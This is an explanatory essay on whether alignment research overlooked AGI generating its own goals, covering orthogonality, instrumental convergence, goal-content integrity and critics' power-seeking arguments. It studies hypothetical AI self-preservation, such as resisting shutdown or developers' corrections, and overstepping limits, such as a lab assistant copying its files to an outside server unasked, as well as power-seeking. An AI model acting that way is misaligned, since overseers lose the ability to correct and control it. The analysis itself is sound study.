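# Has AI alignment research overlooked the possibility that AGI generates its own goals?

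## The claim, and what "its own goals" can mean

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers, their users or humanity at large intend. Much of it concerns future artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Critics sometimes object that the whole field rests on the mistaken assumption that an AGI will pursue only the goals people give it, and that researchers have therefore missed the possibility that it forms goals of its own.

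An unnamed member of Futurium, a European Commission discussion platform, makes a short version of the objection in a post titled *AGI is impossible to control*. The member writes that alignment has a "foundational belief" that an AGI will not come up with its own goals and will simply do what people asked, very effectively. The member calls this belief "absolutely wrong" and the field's failure to see that a "global blind spot". The member briefly argues that reasoning alone would lead an AGI to a goal, and ends by asking whether anyone in AI safety has addressed the problem.

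On 11 January 2024 a commenter, Kristijonas Cyras, replied that the member had probably got the field's assumptions wrong. Cyras wrote that one of the main premises of alignment is that "AGI (as opposed to AI) will come up with its own goals". The reply links to three forum posts as introductory reading, which may or may not support this claim.

Two people who had both read about alignment described its starting point in opposite terms. One of them is wrong if they meant the same thing by "its own goals", but it isn't clear that they did.

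### The vocabulary of the dispute

Most definitions of AGI describe what a system can do without specifying its goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines it as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines it by the ability to do most economically useful cognitive work. An exception is a 2023 policy paper from the Millennium Project, a futures research think tank, which defines AGI as a human-like capacity for novel problem-solving and reasoning "whose goals are set by humans", although the same passage describes the system as continually rewriting its own code.

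That is a published statement of the belief the Futurium member attacks, but it comes from policy writing rather than alignment research. It is also a definition, not a forecast. A system that formed its own goals would fall outside the definition, but that would not make it any less powerful.

Descriptions of alignment can mislead a newcomer in a similar way. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) describes an increasing effort to ensure that AI systems "are aligned to what humans intend". The phrase states an aim, but a newcomer could take it to mean that researchers expect AI systems to do what humans intend. If researchers expected this to happen by itself, they would not need a research programme to achieve it.

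A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, explains that an agent tailors everything else it does to its final goals. The difference matters when circumstances change. If travel became free, someone who saves money only to travel would have no reason to keep saving, but someone who hoards money for its own sake would continue.

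Programmers do not type either kind of goal into a present-day AI system. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it on enormous amounts of text. At each step the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers to make the correct fragment more probable. The developers then give the model tasks, such as answering questions or writing programs, and score its attempts. The algorithm adjusts the numbers to favour whatever produced high scores. Later, a user gives the finished model an instruction in ordinary words.

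The developers choose the training texts, the tasks and the scoring rule, but they do not set the model's parameters one by one and cannot reliably tell from them what the model pursues, if anything. The phrase "the goal people gave it" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the scoring rule, the user's instruction or what the developers intended, and these can differ.

Two theses have shaped much of the argument about what an AGI would pursue. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal (Bostrom 2012, *The Superintelligent Will*). Bostrom's example is an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An AI could be highly skilled in this sense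 and use all of that skill to count sand, because the skill alone would not lead it to judge the goal silly.

Bostrom allows for a few weak constraints, such as that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says that the thesis is about which combinations are logically possible, not how easy it is in practice to give a system a chosen goal. The AI researcher Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, separates a weak form from a strong one. The weak form says that at least one possible agent pursues the goal in question. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or especially complicated, and that pursuing the goal is only as hard as the goal itself.

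According to the other thesis, *instrumental convergence*, agents with very different final goals would adopt some of the same instrumental goals, because some things help with almost any goal. Bostrom, who credits two earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro with pioneering the idea, gives survival as one example. An agent whose final goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. The sand-counter, for example, has a reason to keep running until it finishes the count.

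Together the theses separate two claims that the Futurium member's "foundational belief" treats as one assumption: that a system "will not come up with its own goals" and that it "will do what we asked very effectively". If instrumental convergence is right, doing what people asked very effectively would lead a system to adopt further goals that nobody had asked for.

Bostrom's paper contains something like the belief, but as a supposition. He lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent system (one far beyond human ability) would do. One is that if its designers can engineer it to stably pursue a goal they set, it will pursue that goal. The other two are to look at the motives of the human brain it was copied from, if it was copied from one, and at convergent instrumental reasons. He would hardly need those two if he took the designers' success for granted.

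### Four meanings of "its own goals"

Imagine a university laboratory uses an AI research assistant to find which of forty compounds slow the growth of a bacterium. The assistant reads papers, runs analyses on the university's computers, orders tests and writes up the results. Its developers trained it on thousands of earlier research tasks, and the head of the laboratory gives it assignments in plain English. One morning the staff discover that it has copied its working files to a server outside the university, though nobody told it to. Someone says the assistant must have goals of its own, which could mean at least four things.

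The least exotic is that the assistant adopted an *instrumental goal on the way to a given goal*. The report is due on Monday, the university's computers go down for maintenance over the weekend, and an outside copy lets the work continue. The goal is in one sense still the laboratory's, because the copying serves the assignment, but in another sense it is the assistant's, because nobody requested it and the staff might well have forbidden it. Even a modest assignment can lead to instrumental goals that are not modest. Bostrom considers an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could spend extra resources on checking the count again and again without end, provided that the checking uses up nothing it cares about and it has no better use for the resources.

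The assistant may instead have a *learned goal that nobody intended*. Suppose that during training a completed run could earn a high score, while an interrupted run earned nothing. The developers meant to reward good research, but the training might have produced a system that tries to keep its own runs going, whatever they are for. Both goals led to the same behaviour on every training task, so the developers could not tell from the scores which one the system had learned. Now the assistant copies its files even when an interruption would not harm the research.

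If the orthogonality thesis is right that intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, a more intelligent assistant will not necessarily notice that its goal is a mistake and switch to the one its developers wanted. Yudkowsky gives this as a main reason for discussing the thesis. If people try to build a nice AI and fail, he argues, the AI will not decide to be nice of its own accord.

A *revised final goal*, by contrast, develops while the assistant is working. Suppose the assistant began with the final goal the laboratory wanted, to help this group learn about these compounds. After months of reading about drug-resistant infections, it concludes that such results ought to belong to everyone and puts the files where others can reach them. This is goal revision, a change in the final goal that comes from the system's own reasoning or experience. The final goal can also change without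 any such conclusion, which is goal drift. If the assistant writes notes to itself after each session and words the task a little differently each time, "find the compounds that work" may become "keep the project going" over many sessions.

An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it keeps that goal, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to it. Bostrom calls this tendency *goal-content integrity*, and it is a standard reason to expect agents to revise their final goals rarely. He also lists exceptions. An agent might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. A person who does not much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

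Philosophers who write on autonomy often count a goal as an agent's own only if the agent can do something like revise it. In *Autonomy*, Wheeler asks what a machine would need before it had self-generated goals of the kind that people fear in a superintelligence. He begins with three features proposed by the philosopher Margaret Boden: the agent's past experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, those mechanisms arose within the agent rather than by outside design, and the agent can reflect on them and modify them. Each feature comes in degrees, so autonomy does too. Wheeler thinks that even an agent with all three to a high degree would not be fully autonomous unless it could also arrive at a life-plan of its own and modify it in the light of experience and evidence.

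By that standard, the assistant that rethinks who should have the results comes closest, and the assistant with a Monday deadline hardly counts. But the standard raises hard questions, such as what makes a plan the agent's own and whether life-planning requires consciousness. The laboratory doesn't have to answer them before it starts to worry, because the files are on the outside server whatever the answers are.

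The last possibility is a *goal reached by reason alone*. In this case, the assistant is switched on with no assignment, and its training has left it with no preferences, only the ability to reason. It considers what it knows, concludes that there is something it must do, and copies its files for that reason. This is what the Futurium member has in mind. The orthogonality thesis allows that some peculiar mind might work like this, but it conflicts with the stronger idea that reason would lead every sufficiently intelligent mind to the same goal. Yudkowsky calls such ideas "inevitablist theses", and one of his examples is the claim that any AI will pursue only its own survival as a final end.

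The copied files look the same in all four stories, but the staff could test for three of them. If the goal is instrumental, the copying should stop once they cancel the assignment or keep the university's computers on. A learned goal should show up in unrelated assignments from the first day. A revised goal should be absent at first and appear later, and the assistant's notes may record the change. The staff have no comparable test for a goal reached by reason alone, because that story requires a reasoner that starts with no goals or leanings. A trained assistant never starts that way, so whatever it does without an assignment may be left over from its training.

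The remedies also differ. Better instructions might address an unwanted instrumental goal, better training might address a bad learned goal, and regular checks over a long deployment might address goal revision or drift. None of these would help if any sufficiently intelligent system would arrive at a certain goal by reason alone. The title of the Futurium post would begin to follow from its premise only in that case.

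The member and Cyras could also be talking about different kinds of goals. The member argues for a goal that comes from reason alone. Cyras comments that the argument amounts to the instrumental convergence thesis, which is about what an agent does to achieve a goal it already has. Alignment researchers may well expect an AGI to "come up with its own goals" in this instrumental sense and still reject the member's view.

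### Four meanings of "overlooked"

The member's words, "totally overlooked", suggest that nobody in the field has mentioned the possibility. This is the strongest reading and the easiest to refute, because one clear discussion is enough if it predates the accusation and addresses the same meaning of "its own goals".

A critic can fall back on the claim that researchers have mentioned the possibility but *framed it wrongly*. Citations alone can't refute this claim, but the critic has to identify something the usual framing leaves out, for example by arguing that a theory that assumes an agent's final goal is fixed cannot describe an agent whose final goal changes. The defender then has to show either that the theory can be extended or that the omission does no harm.

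The field may also *know of the problem but do little work on it*. Settling this requires measuring the share of papers, researchers or money devoted to the problem. A problem can be on record and still be neglected. For example, the survey by Everitt and colleagues lists less obvious problems that had received "comparatively less attention", including the possibility that an AGI launches copies of itself to help with a task and that the copies keep running after its operators have shut down the original. Little work is not always a fault, because a problem can be improbable or so ill-defined that nobody knows how to begin.

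Finally, *specialists may know of the problem while the wider AI profession does not*. The member reports spending a lot of time trying to understand alignment and still had to ask whether anybody was addressing the issue. One person's experience is weak evidence about a profession, but it fits this reading better than it fits the claim of total silence. The Millennium Project's definition of AGI also supports this reading, at least for people who write policy.

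Four meanings of "its own goals" and four of "overlooked" give sixteen different accusations, and evidence for one may not support another. Bostrom's 2012 paper already answers three of them. It sets out the case for convergent instrumental goals, describes situations in which an agent would change its final goals, and argues that the orthogonality thesis survives the objection that enough intelligence might bring beliefs that necessarily motivate. That objection is close to the idea of a goal from reason alone. None of Bostrom's three routes to prediction deals with learned goals, which training might instil by accident, so that row of the table needs other evidence.

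| "Its own goals" means | No mention | Wrong framing | Little work | Only specialists know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental goals on the way to a given goal | False: in print by 2012 | Open: do all capable agents form them, or only some? | Open | Open |
| Learned goals that nobody intended | Open | Open: is "goal" the right word for what training produces? | Open | Open |
| Final goals that change through reasoning or drift | False: in print by 2012 | Open: does the field treat final goals as fixed? | Open | Open |
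| A goal reached by reason alone | False: in print by 2012 | Open: does the orthogonality thesis dismiss it too quickly? | Open | Open |

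## The argument that reason alone would give an AGI a goal

An AGI could get a goal from an instruction, from its training or from gradual change over a long deployment. Some critics of alignment research argue that it would need none of these, because an AGI with no goal would arrive at one by reasoning, and that every AGI would arrive at the same one.

In *AGI is impossible to control*, the Futurium member argues in three steps that reason alone would give an AGI a goal. An imagined AGI reflects that it does not know what it does not know, infers that there might be threats it is unaware of, and concludes that it must find and eliminate them. The first two steps are hard to fault. The third introduces a "must" that is absent from the first two, and Cyras called this step a non sequitur.

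Posts on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, give fuller versions of the argument and probably share a single author. A commenter on *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible* links to an earlier attack on the orthogonality thesis and attributes it to the same person. *Alignment is not intelligent* and *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* also use the same odd puzzle about a machine that makes cups. The Futurium post makes nearly the same argument, but that doesn't establish who wrote it.

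In *Alignment is not intelligent*, the LessWrong author argues that an intelligence with no goal would realise that it might have a preference later, so it would not regard all outcomes as equally good. It would choose actions that prepare it for as many preferences as possible, which the author calls "basically power seeking". In *Orthogonality Thesis burden of proof*, the agent realises that it might already care about something without knowing it, and searches endlessly for what that is. In *God vs AI scientifically*, the agent looks for a "fundamental ought", a goal that would bind it whatever its designers wanted.

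### The argument in its best form

These versions share a structure that is stronger than the three steps on Futurium:

1. An agent with no known goal cannot rule out that there is a goal it ought to pursue, or that it will come to have one.
2. If there is no such goal, nothing the agent does matters, so preparing costs it nothing.
3. If there is such a goal, the agent will do better at it with more knowledge, more resources and a longer existence.
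4. Preparing is therefore never worse than not preparing, and sometimes better.
5. A rational agent chooses an option that is never worse and sometimes better.
6. So a rational agent with no known goal gathers knowledge, resources and security, which together amount to power.

This form of the argument requires only that an objective goal be possible. Any possibility, however small, is enough, because supposedly nothing is lost by preparing for a goal that turns out not to exist.

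The LessWrong author extends the argument to agents that already have a goal. In *Orthogonality Thesis burden of proof*, the given goal becomes "irrelevant" once the agent understands how much it doesn't know, much as intelligence overrides instinct. The author needs this extension because, as a commenter under *Alignment is not intelligent* pointed out, the orthogonality thesis doesn't cover intelligences that have no goals. The author answered that most of the logic carries over. But Premise 2 does not, because a paperclip maker that uses metal to prepare for other goals has less metal for paperclips.

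### Better by whose measure?

Premises 4 and 5 use the words "worse" and "better" even for an agent with no goal, but these words need a standard. The word "threat" in the Futurium version needs one too. A flood threatens a farmer who wants a harvest, but an AGI with no preferences has nothing to lose in a flood, a shutdown or anything else.

A defender could answer that nobody can ignore a threat, because a danger that an agent could safely ignore would not be a threat. But by that definition, an agent with no preferences faces no threats. The LessWrong author argues similarly in *God vs AI scientifically* that an agent must follow a fundamental "ought" over one its designers assumed, because the fundamental one "is preferred by definition". Even if we accept that definition of a fundamental ought, it doesn't follow that any particular machine would prefer it.

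The Futurium member expects an objection from Hume's law, the principle that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The member answers that Hume's law assumes there are no objective norms, when nobody knows whether there are any. But the principle is about which statements follow from which, and someone who believes in objective norms can accept it. If such norms exist, an AGI might discover them, but it would still need a disposition to act on them. It would need a further disposition to act on the mere possibility that they exist.

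Preparing for a future preference therefore already looks like a goal. The LessWrong author discussed this objection with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, after asking it to defend the orthogonality thesis. Claude suggested that caring about future preferences already assumes something like a goal. The author agreed that it was "goal like" but said that it arises from uncertainty about the future, which nobody can deny. Claude eventually conceded the whole argument, but this is weak evidence because, as a commenter noted, people can convince language models of a lot of things if they push hard enough. The author's answer also doesn't meet the objection, because an agent can be uncertain about which future will happen without preferring one to another.

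The author's everyday examples make this gap hard to see because the people in them already want things. In one, a traveller accepts free checked baggage without having a present use for it. In another, from *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, a crowd has to choose among five alternatives, and the representatives of various religions and philosophies can't agree on the best. A simple man then proposes the one that leaves the most freedom to change the decision later. This is sensible advice for the crowd because they want to choose well and expect to care about the result. A crowd that was indifferent to every outcome, including having chosen badly, would have no reason to follow it.

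### Three agents and a sealed envelope

The argument does work for one kind of agent. A commenter under *God vs AI scientifically* imagines an AI whose utility function, the rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them, is whatever function someone has written in a letter on Mount Everest. That AI would care enormously about finding the letter.

A numerical example shows why. Suppose an envelope contains one of three goals: to have as many paperclips as possible (45% likely), to have as many cups as possible (45%), or to have used as little material as possible (10%). The agent will see the goal in a year. Before then, it can build a wire-bending machine that makes only paperclips, build a general workshop that makes both paperclips and cups slightly less well, or do nothing. Each choice gets a score from 0 to 100 for how well it would serve each goal.

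| Choice | Paperclips (45%) | Cups (45%) | Little material (10%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Build the wire-bending machine | 100 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Build the general workshop | 80 | 80 | 0 | 72 |

The expected score is the sum of each score multiplied by the chance of that goal. For the workshop, it is 0.45 × 80 + 0.45 × 80 + 0.10 × 0 = 72.

Suppose the agent's designers built it to satisfy whatever goal the envelope contains. It will build the workshop, which has the highest expected score. It prepares for a goal it doesn't know, as the LessWrong author predicts, but it does so because its designers gave it the aim of satisfying the goal in the envelope.

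A paperclip maker considers only the paperclip column, because it has no reason to do what the envelope says. It builds the wire-bending machine, and would build it even if it knew for certain that the envelope said "cups".

An agent with no preferences can do the same arithmetic. It can correctly report that the workshop has an expected score of 72, but it doesn't prefer 72 to 10. It might then pick at random, take the first option on the list or stop, depending on how its designers made it handle ties.

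The LessWrong author could reply that the agent may end up with the envelope's goal, for instance if its operators install it after a year, and would then have a use for the workshop. *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* isolates this point in a puzzle. A superintelligent agent makes cups, knows that its final goal will change to paperclips on New Year's Eve, and can take only one action, which is to start a paperclip factory. The author thinks an intelligent agent would start the factory now because it knows what it will want later.

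A commenter under *Alignment is not intelligent* answers that the cup maker has no preference about when the factory starts, because every starting time leads to the same number of cups. If it is programmed to choose whatever leads to more cups and to break ties at random, it will choose a starting time at random. An agent that did as the author expects would instead be maximising whatever number will be stored in a variable called "utility". One could build such an agent, but its goal would differ from the cup maker's.

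The author replied that the cup maker's algorithm is not intelligent, since a smarter agent would notice that other things might be much more important than cups. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only a skill, while the author also includes a concern to find out what is worth pursuing. The author's definition makes it nearly true by definition that every intelligent agent looks beyond its given goal. People would still have to worry about machines that lacked this concern and were extremely good at making cups.

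The envelope also creates a problem for premise 4, that preparing is never worse than not preparing. If the goal in the envelope is "little material", the workshop scores 0 and doing nothing scores 100. An agent that prepares for any goal has to take this one into account. If its probability were 50%, with 25% for each of the others, doing nothing would score 50 and the workshop only 40. Doing nothing scores higher whenever the probability is above about 44%, and an agent that knew nothing about the goal would have no particular reason to put it at 10%.

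*God vs AI scientifically* answers a related objection by saying that an agent that has weighed every such wager against its opposite is still left with a reason to seek power, because "It is always better to have more power." A commenter replied that more power is better if all else is equal, which it isn't when power takes effort and resources. Premise 2 relied on the claim that preparing is free, and this answer needs that claim to hold for every candidate goal as well, which it doesn't.

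### Tiny chances of infinite value

The author also argues for the conclusion by making the stakes infinite. This argument relies on a puzzle known as *Pascal's mugging*, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You are almost certain that he is lying. But if you multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, he can always promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it rational to live as a believer.

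People usually tell the story to show that something is wrong with this way of making decisions. *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible* treats it as a description of what a rational AGI would do. The proposition that an outcome with infinite utility exists might be true, or might be unknowable, so its probability is above zero. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is infinite. The paper concludes that once an AGI considers the proposition, it will pursue that outcome above everything else, whatever goal people gave it.

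The author cites two results from logic to argue that some truths are unknowable. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any suitable consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Fitch's paradox shows that if every truth could be known, every truth would already be known. Neither result assigns a probability to the existence of infinite utility. One commenter objected that "outcome with infinite utility" might have no definite meaning, in which case it has no probability. The author asked for proof that the phrase was nonsense, and the commenter gave up.

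Suppose the phrase does make sense. Another commenter in the same thread imagines an action with a 99% chance of an infinitely good outcome and a 0.001% chance of an infinitely bad one. Its expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The author replied that this breakdown is not a valid argument, since nobody can rule out that such an outcome exists. But the author needs the calculation to favour power-seeking, and it can't do that without a defined result. Leaving out the infinitely bad outcomes doesn't help much. If every action, including the AGI switching itself off, has some minute chance of leading to infinite value, then every action has the same infinite expected value.

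The argument also requires an outcome that has infinite utility for the agent itself. A machine that wants up to a million paperclips and nothing more has no such outcome, and the agent with no preferences has no utilities at all.

### Whether intelligence fixes goals

The idea that reason could give an AGI a goal had already appeared in the academic literature, although philosophers have mostly discussed moral goals. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the orthogonality thesis partly because he found the opposite view "surprisingly common". He mentions work by András Kornai that builds on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who held that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Kornai and Gewirth expect reason to lead to morality, whereas the LessWrong author expects it to lead to power.

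Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. Like Bostrom, he excludes minds that want to be less intelligent, and he adds that an agent could hardly function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to describe. He therefore defends the narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, if the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

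His argument begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. No computer could run AIXI, but we can imagine a similar agent designing a machine that could exist in our world and would serve a given goal as well as possible. If the design succeeds, such a machine is possible. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore name a goal for which the design would fail. They must also claim that a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive could not build an efficient machine with that goal, and that no training or evolution could produce one.

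The LessWrong author's view implies these strong claims in the case of paperclips. If all intelligent agents converge on endless power-seeking for its own sake, a million years of effort could not produce an intelligent paperclip maker. The author could reply that even the ideal agent would abandon paperclips once it thought hard enough. But the formula that defines AIXI has no step at which it reconsiders its reward, so this reply again depends on refusing to call such a system intelligent.

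In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung answers two philosophical objections to the orthogonality thesis. The first is that moral reasoning is part of general reasoning, so a superintelligence would be good at it and would see that making paperclips is not a worthwhile final goal. The second, from Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, is that if people can reconsider their goals, a superintelligence should be able to do so too. Dung accepts that it might have both abilities, but argues that it might write excellent ethics papers and still have no motive to act on them, since goal-content integrity, the tendency to preserve existing goals, would normally lead it to keep the goal it has. In a summary of the paper, Dung compares this to wanting your football team to win. You would have a reason not to start supporting the other side, because you might then help it beat your team.

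The other objection comes from Olle Häggström, who combines three views: there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence could know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is to some extent motivated to do it. Together these views seem to guarantee that a superintelligence would have some motive to act morally. Two of them are common among specialists in the foundations of ethics. In a 2020 survey cited by Dung, about 65% of these specialists accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards the link between judgement and motivation.

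He replies that the link restricts what counts as a sincere moral judgement but doesn't predict what a machine will do. A superintelligence could still announce that killing is wrong and then turn everybody into paperclips. Philosophers who accept the link would say that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that would not make it less dangerous.

The same reply applies to the LessWrong argument if one replaces "I morally ought to do this" with "there may be something I ought to do". A machine could understand the sentence, assign it a probability and carry on as before. Dung's football example fits less well, because a machine with no goal has nothing like a team to be loyal to and so has no reason to resist acquiring a goal, though it has no reason to acquire one either.

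Dung also offers evidence for orthogonality. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more of a reward that its developers specify, can make systems excellent at pursuing very different rewards, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because circling collects points. Dung treats the reward as the system's final goal, though that is disputable. He also leaves open whether developers could train a superintelligence's wide-ranging abilities with an arbitrary reward.

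### Possible minds and likely minds

All of this concerns which minds are possible. Armstrong says explicitly that he is arguing only that agents with the various combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, not that intelligence and goals vary freely. He gives designers much the same warning as Yudkowsky does, that intelligence will not supply good goals by itself. A commenter under *God vs AI scientifically* compares the thesis to the claim that someone could make a website that works exactly like Facebook but is red, which is obviously true but is no evidence of how many websites are red.

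Even if a superintelligence could in principle have almost any goal, a critic may still be right about the goals of the systems people will build. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations may be closely connected to learning to respond to the world in general. If so, a superintelligence would, in Dung's words, "very likely, although not necessarily" have morally appropriate goals. That is compatible with the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom states it, but it would remove much of the reason to fear a superintelligence.

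The same gap leaves room for a more modest version of the LessWrong claim, that most AGIs people actually build will seek power, though exceptions are possible. Logic alone can't establish this version, which needs evidence about how developers train AGIs or which ones survive. A commenter under *Alignment is not intelligent* suggests that if several intelligences competed for resources over a long time, at least the obviously suicidal ones would disappear. The author replied that this was not the point. That reply is correct, because the commenter's argument relies on competition as well as reason.

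Only premise 3 of the argument survives, and only if the agent already has some goal. A commenter under *Orthogonality Thesis burden of proof* accepted that power-seeking is convergent and called this a key part of many standard arguments for the danger of AGI. The commenter objected only to the idea that it refutes orthogonality, which concerns the goals an AGI could have rather than what it would do to achieve them. Cyras made a similar point on Futurium by quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line about a robot, "you can't bring coffee if you're dead". A robot told to bring coffee has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, but it would have no such reason without that order or some other goal.

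The paperclip maker might still build the general workshop if the workshop could repair its own machines and so produce more paperclips in the long run. It would then gather metal, tools and knowledge much as the envelope agent does, and an observer might not be able to tell the two apart. How often this would happen is a separate dispute. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges arguments that predict power-seeking on the grounds that power is useful for many different goals.

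## The argument that the field wrongly treats final goals as fixed

An agent with no goals has no reason to adopt one, but an AGI that people build will probably start with some. Several critics argue that alignment researchers picture an AGI whose final goal never changes, and so cannot describe one that rethinks its final goal as it learns. On this view, an AGI generates its own goals by revising the ones it has, and researchers have overlooked this possibility by framing the problem wrongly. This is the most serious form of the blind-spot claim, because the standard theory does predict that final goals will mostly stay the same.

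### Why an agent would keep its final goal

The prediction rests on goal-content integrity, which Omohundro argued for in 2008 and Bostrom developed in his 2012 paper and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, explain it with an AGI that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. It hasn't switched yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching to thumbtacks would probably produce fewer, so it keeps the goal it has.

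In a well-known illustration, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he currently objects to killing and can foresee what he would do after taking it. He would be content with his new goal afterwards, but that gives him no reason to take the pill.

By the same reasoning, developers' mistakes are hard to correct. If developers give an AGI a slightly wrong final goal, it has the same reason to refuse their correction as Gandhi has to refuse the pill. This is why some alignment researchers believe people may have only one chance to get the goal right.

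Critics have questioned all three conditions of the argument: that the agent has a final goal definite enough to rank the options, that it foresees what a change of goal would lead to, and that it chooses whatever its present goal ranks highest.

### Totschnig's objection and Dennis's reply

*Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) makes the fullest philosophical argument against treating final goals as fixed. Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it chooses its own actions in traffic, although someone else has set its goal of driving safely and efficiently from one place to another. Philosophers usually mean something stronger by autonomy. Kant described it as the capacity to "give oneself the law", to decide for oneself what to aim at. Totschnig calls an AI with this capacity fully autonomous. Such an AI might decide to devote itself to knowledge or to justice. Wheeler similarly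 requires that an autonomous agent be able to arrive at its own life-plan and modify it.

Totschnig says that most writers on the long-term risks of AI hold that no artificial agent could be autonomous in this sense. According to this "predominant view", an agent cannot rationally change its final goal because the change would be bad for that goal. His extended abstract of *Fully autonomous AI* attributes the view to Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Omohundro, Domingos, and Yampolskiy and Fox. Totschnig thinks it relies on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are.

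One of these assumptions is that a goal has a settled meaning. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply in the same journal, Dennis (2020) recounts how Totschnig uses the paperclip example against it. The goal "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether a plastic clip counts, or a staple, or a clip too small to hold any paper, so the agent has to work this out from what it knows about the world. Totschnig, following an earlier paper by Petersen, finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence that understands what paperclips are for but can't widen its concept of a paperclip to match. A goal such as "serve humanity" leaves far more to interpretation.

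Totschnig adds that agents interpret and choose their goals in light of their values, which rank above goals and give them their authority. A general AI would develop an understanding of the world and of itself, and it might learn or evolve values along the way. It might also conclude that all values are arbitrary. In any of these cases, it could drop the goal its designers gave it. He claims only that this is possible in general, not that anyone could build such an AI today. But if it is possible, choosing the right final goal at the start would not guarantee safety.

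The paperclip example shows that an agent's conception of its goal can change, but it is less clear that the goal itself does. Suppose an AGI learns that people use paperclips to keep sheets together and that folders do this better. If its goal was to keep sheets together, it will start making folders, but only as a better way to achieve the same goal. If its goal was to make pieces of wire bent into a certain shape, the information about folders is irrelevant. Its developers may not know which of these goals it has until it learns about folders. That is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't show that the AGI has rationally abandoned a final goal.

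Values raise a similar difficulty. If an agent stops making paperclips because doing so conflicts with its values, a defender of the standard theory can say that those values were its final goal all along. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström recounts giving roughly this answer when the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. He replied that an AI that switched for this reason was never a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal was to make paperclips until it found a worthier goal and then to pursue that one.

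This answer protects the theory from counterexamples, but only by making final goals fixed by definition. If every apparent change of final goal proves that the real goal was something else, the theory no longer predicts what an AI will do. Developers who have watched a system make paperclips for a year want to know whether it will still make them next year, and it doesn't help them to learn that, if it stops, it had a different goal from the beginning.

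Dennis, a computer scientist, agrees with Totschnig that AI systems may well change their final goals, but for less philosophical reasons. She points out that the usual argument against this assumes a perfect reasoner. Real systems have limited time and memory, so they may settle for a plan that is good enough. A paperclip maker that accepts any plan expected to yield a million paperclips might accept one that yields them and then rewrites its goal. Real systems also make mistakes, because a perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world. An agent that would never knowingly change its goal might still do so by accident, for instance by installing a faster planning program without realising that the program also alters how it scores outcomes.

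She also rejects Totschnig's definition of autonomy. An AI whose permanent final goal is the good of humanity might make paperclips until the world has enough, then move on to something more useful. Many people would call this AI fully autonomous, although its final goal never changes. She doesn't think the paperclip example proves anything either, since a rigid superintelligence isn't impossible just because we can't imagine one.

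Dennis's argument is the stronger of the two as a prediction, because it depends only on limited time and ordinary error. But it gives less support to the complaint that the field has misunderstood goals, because an agent that loses its goal through haste or a bad forecast hasn't reconsidered what is worth pursuing. Dennis also leaves open the possibility, which Totschnig tends to exclude, that people could build in the values that guide a system's choice of goals. If people specified those values accurately and the values couldn't change, an AI might be both fully autonomous and safe.

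### When the standard theory itself predicts a change

Totschnig is right that goal-content integrity is central to the literature. Miller and colleagues call the theory it belongs to "the best and pretty much only game in town" for guessing what an AGI would want. But "cannot" overstates what the theory's founders believed. In a 2008 passage that Miller and colleagues quote, Omohundro gives three situations in which changing an agent's utility function might be desirable: the agent has preferences about the form of the function itself, storing the function uses substantial resources, or the change would make the agent's threats more believable. For example, an agent might add a desire for revenge and let its opponents see it, so that they won't attack.

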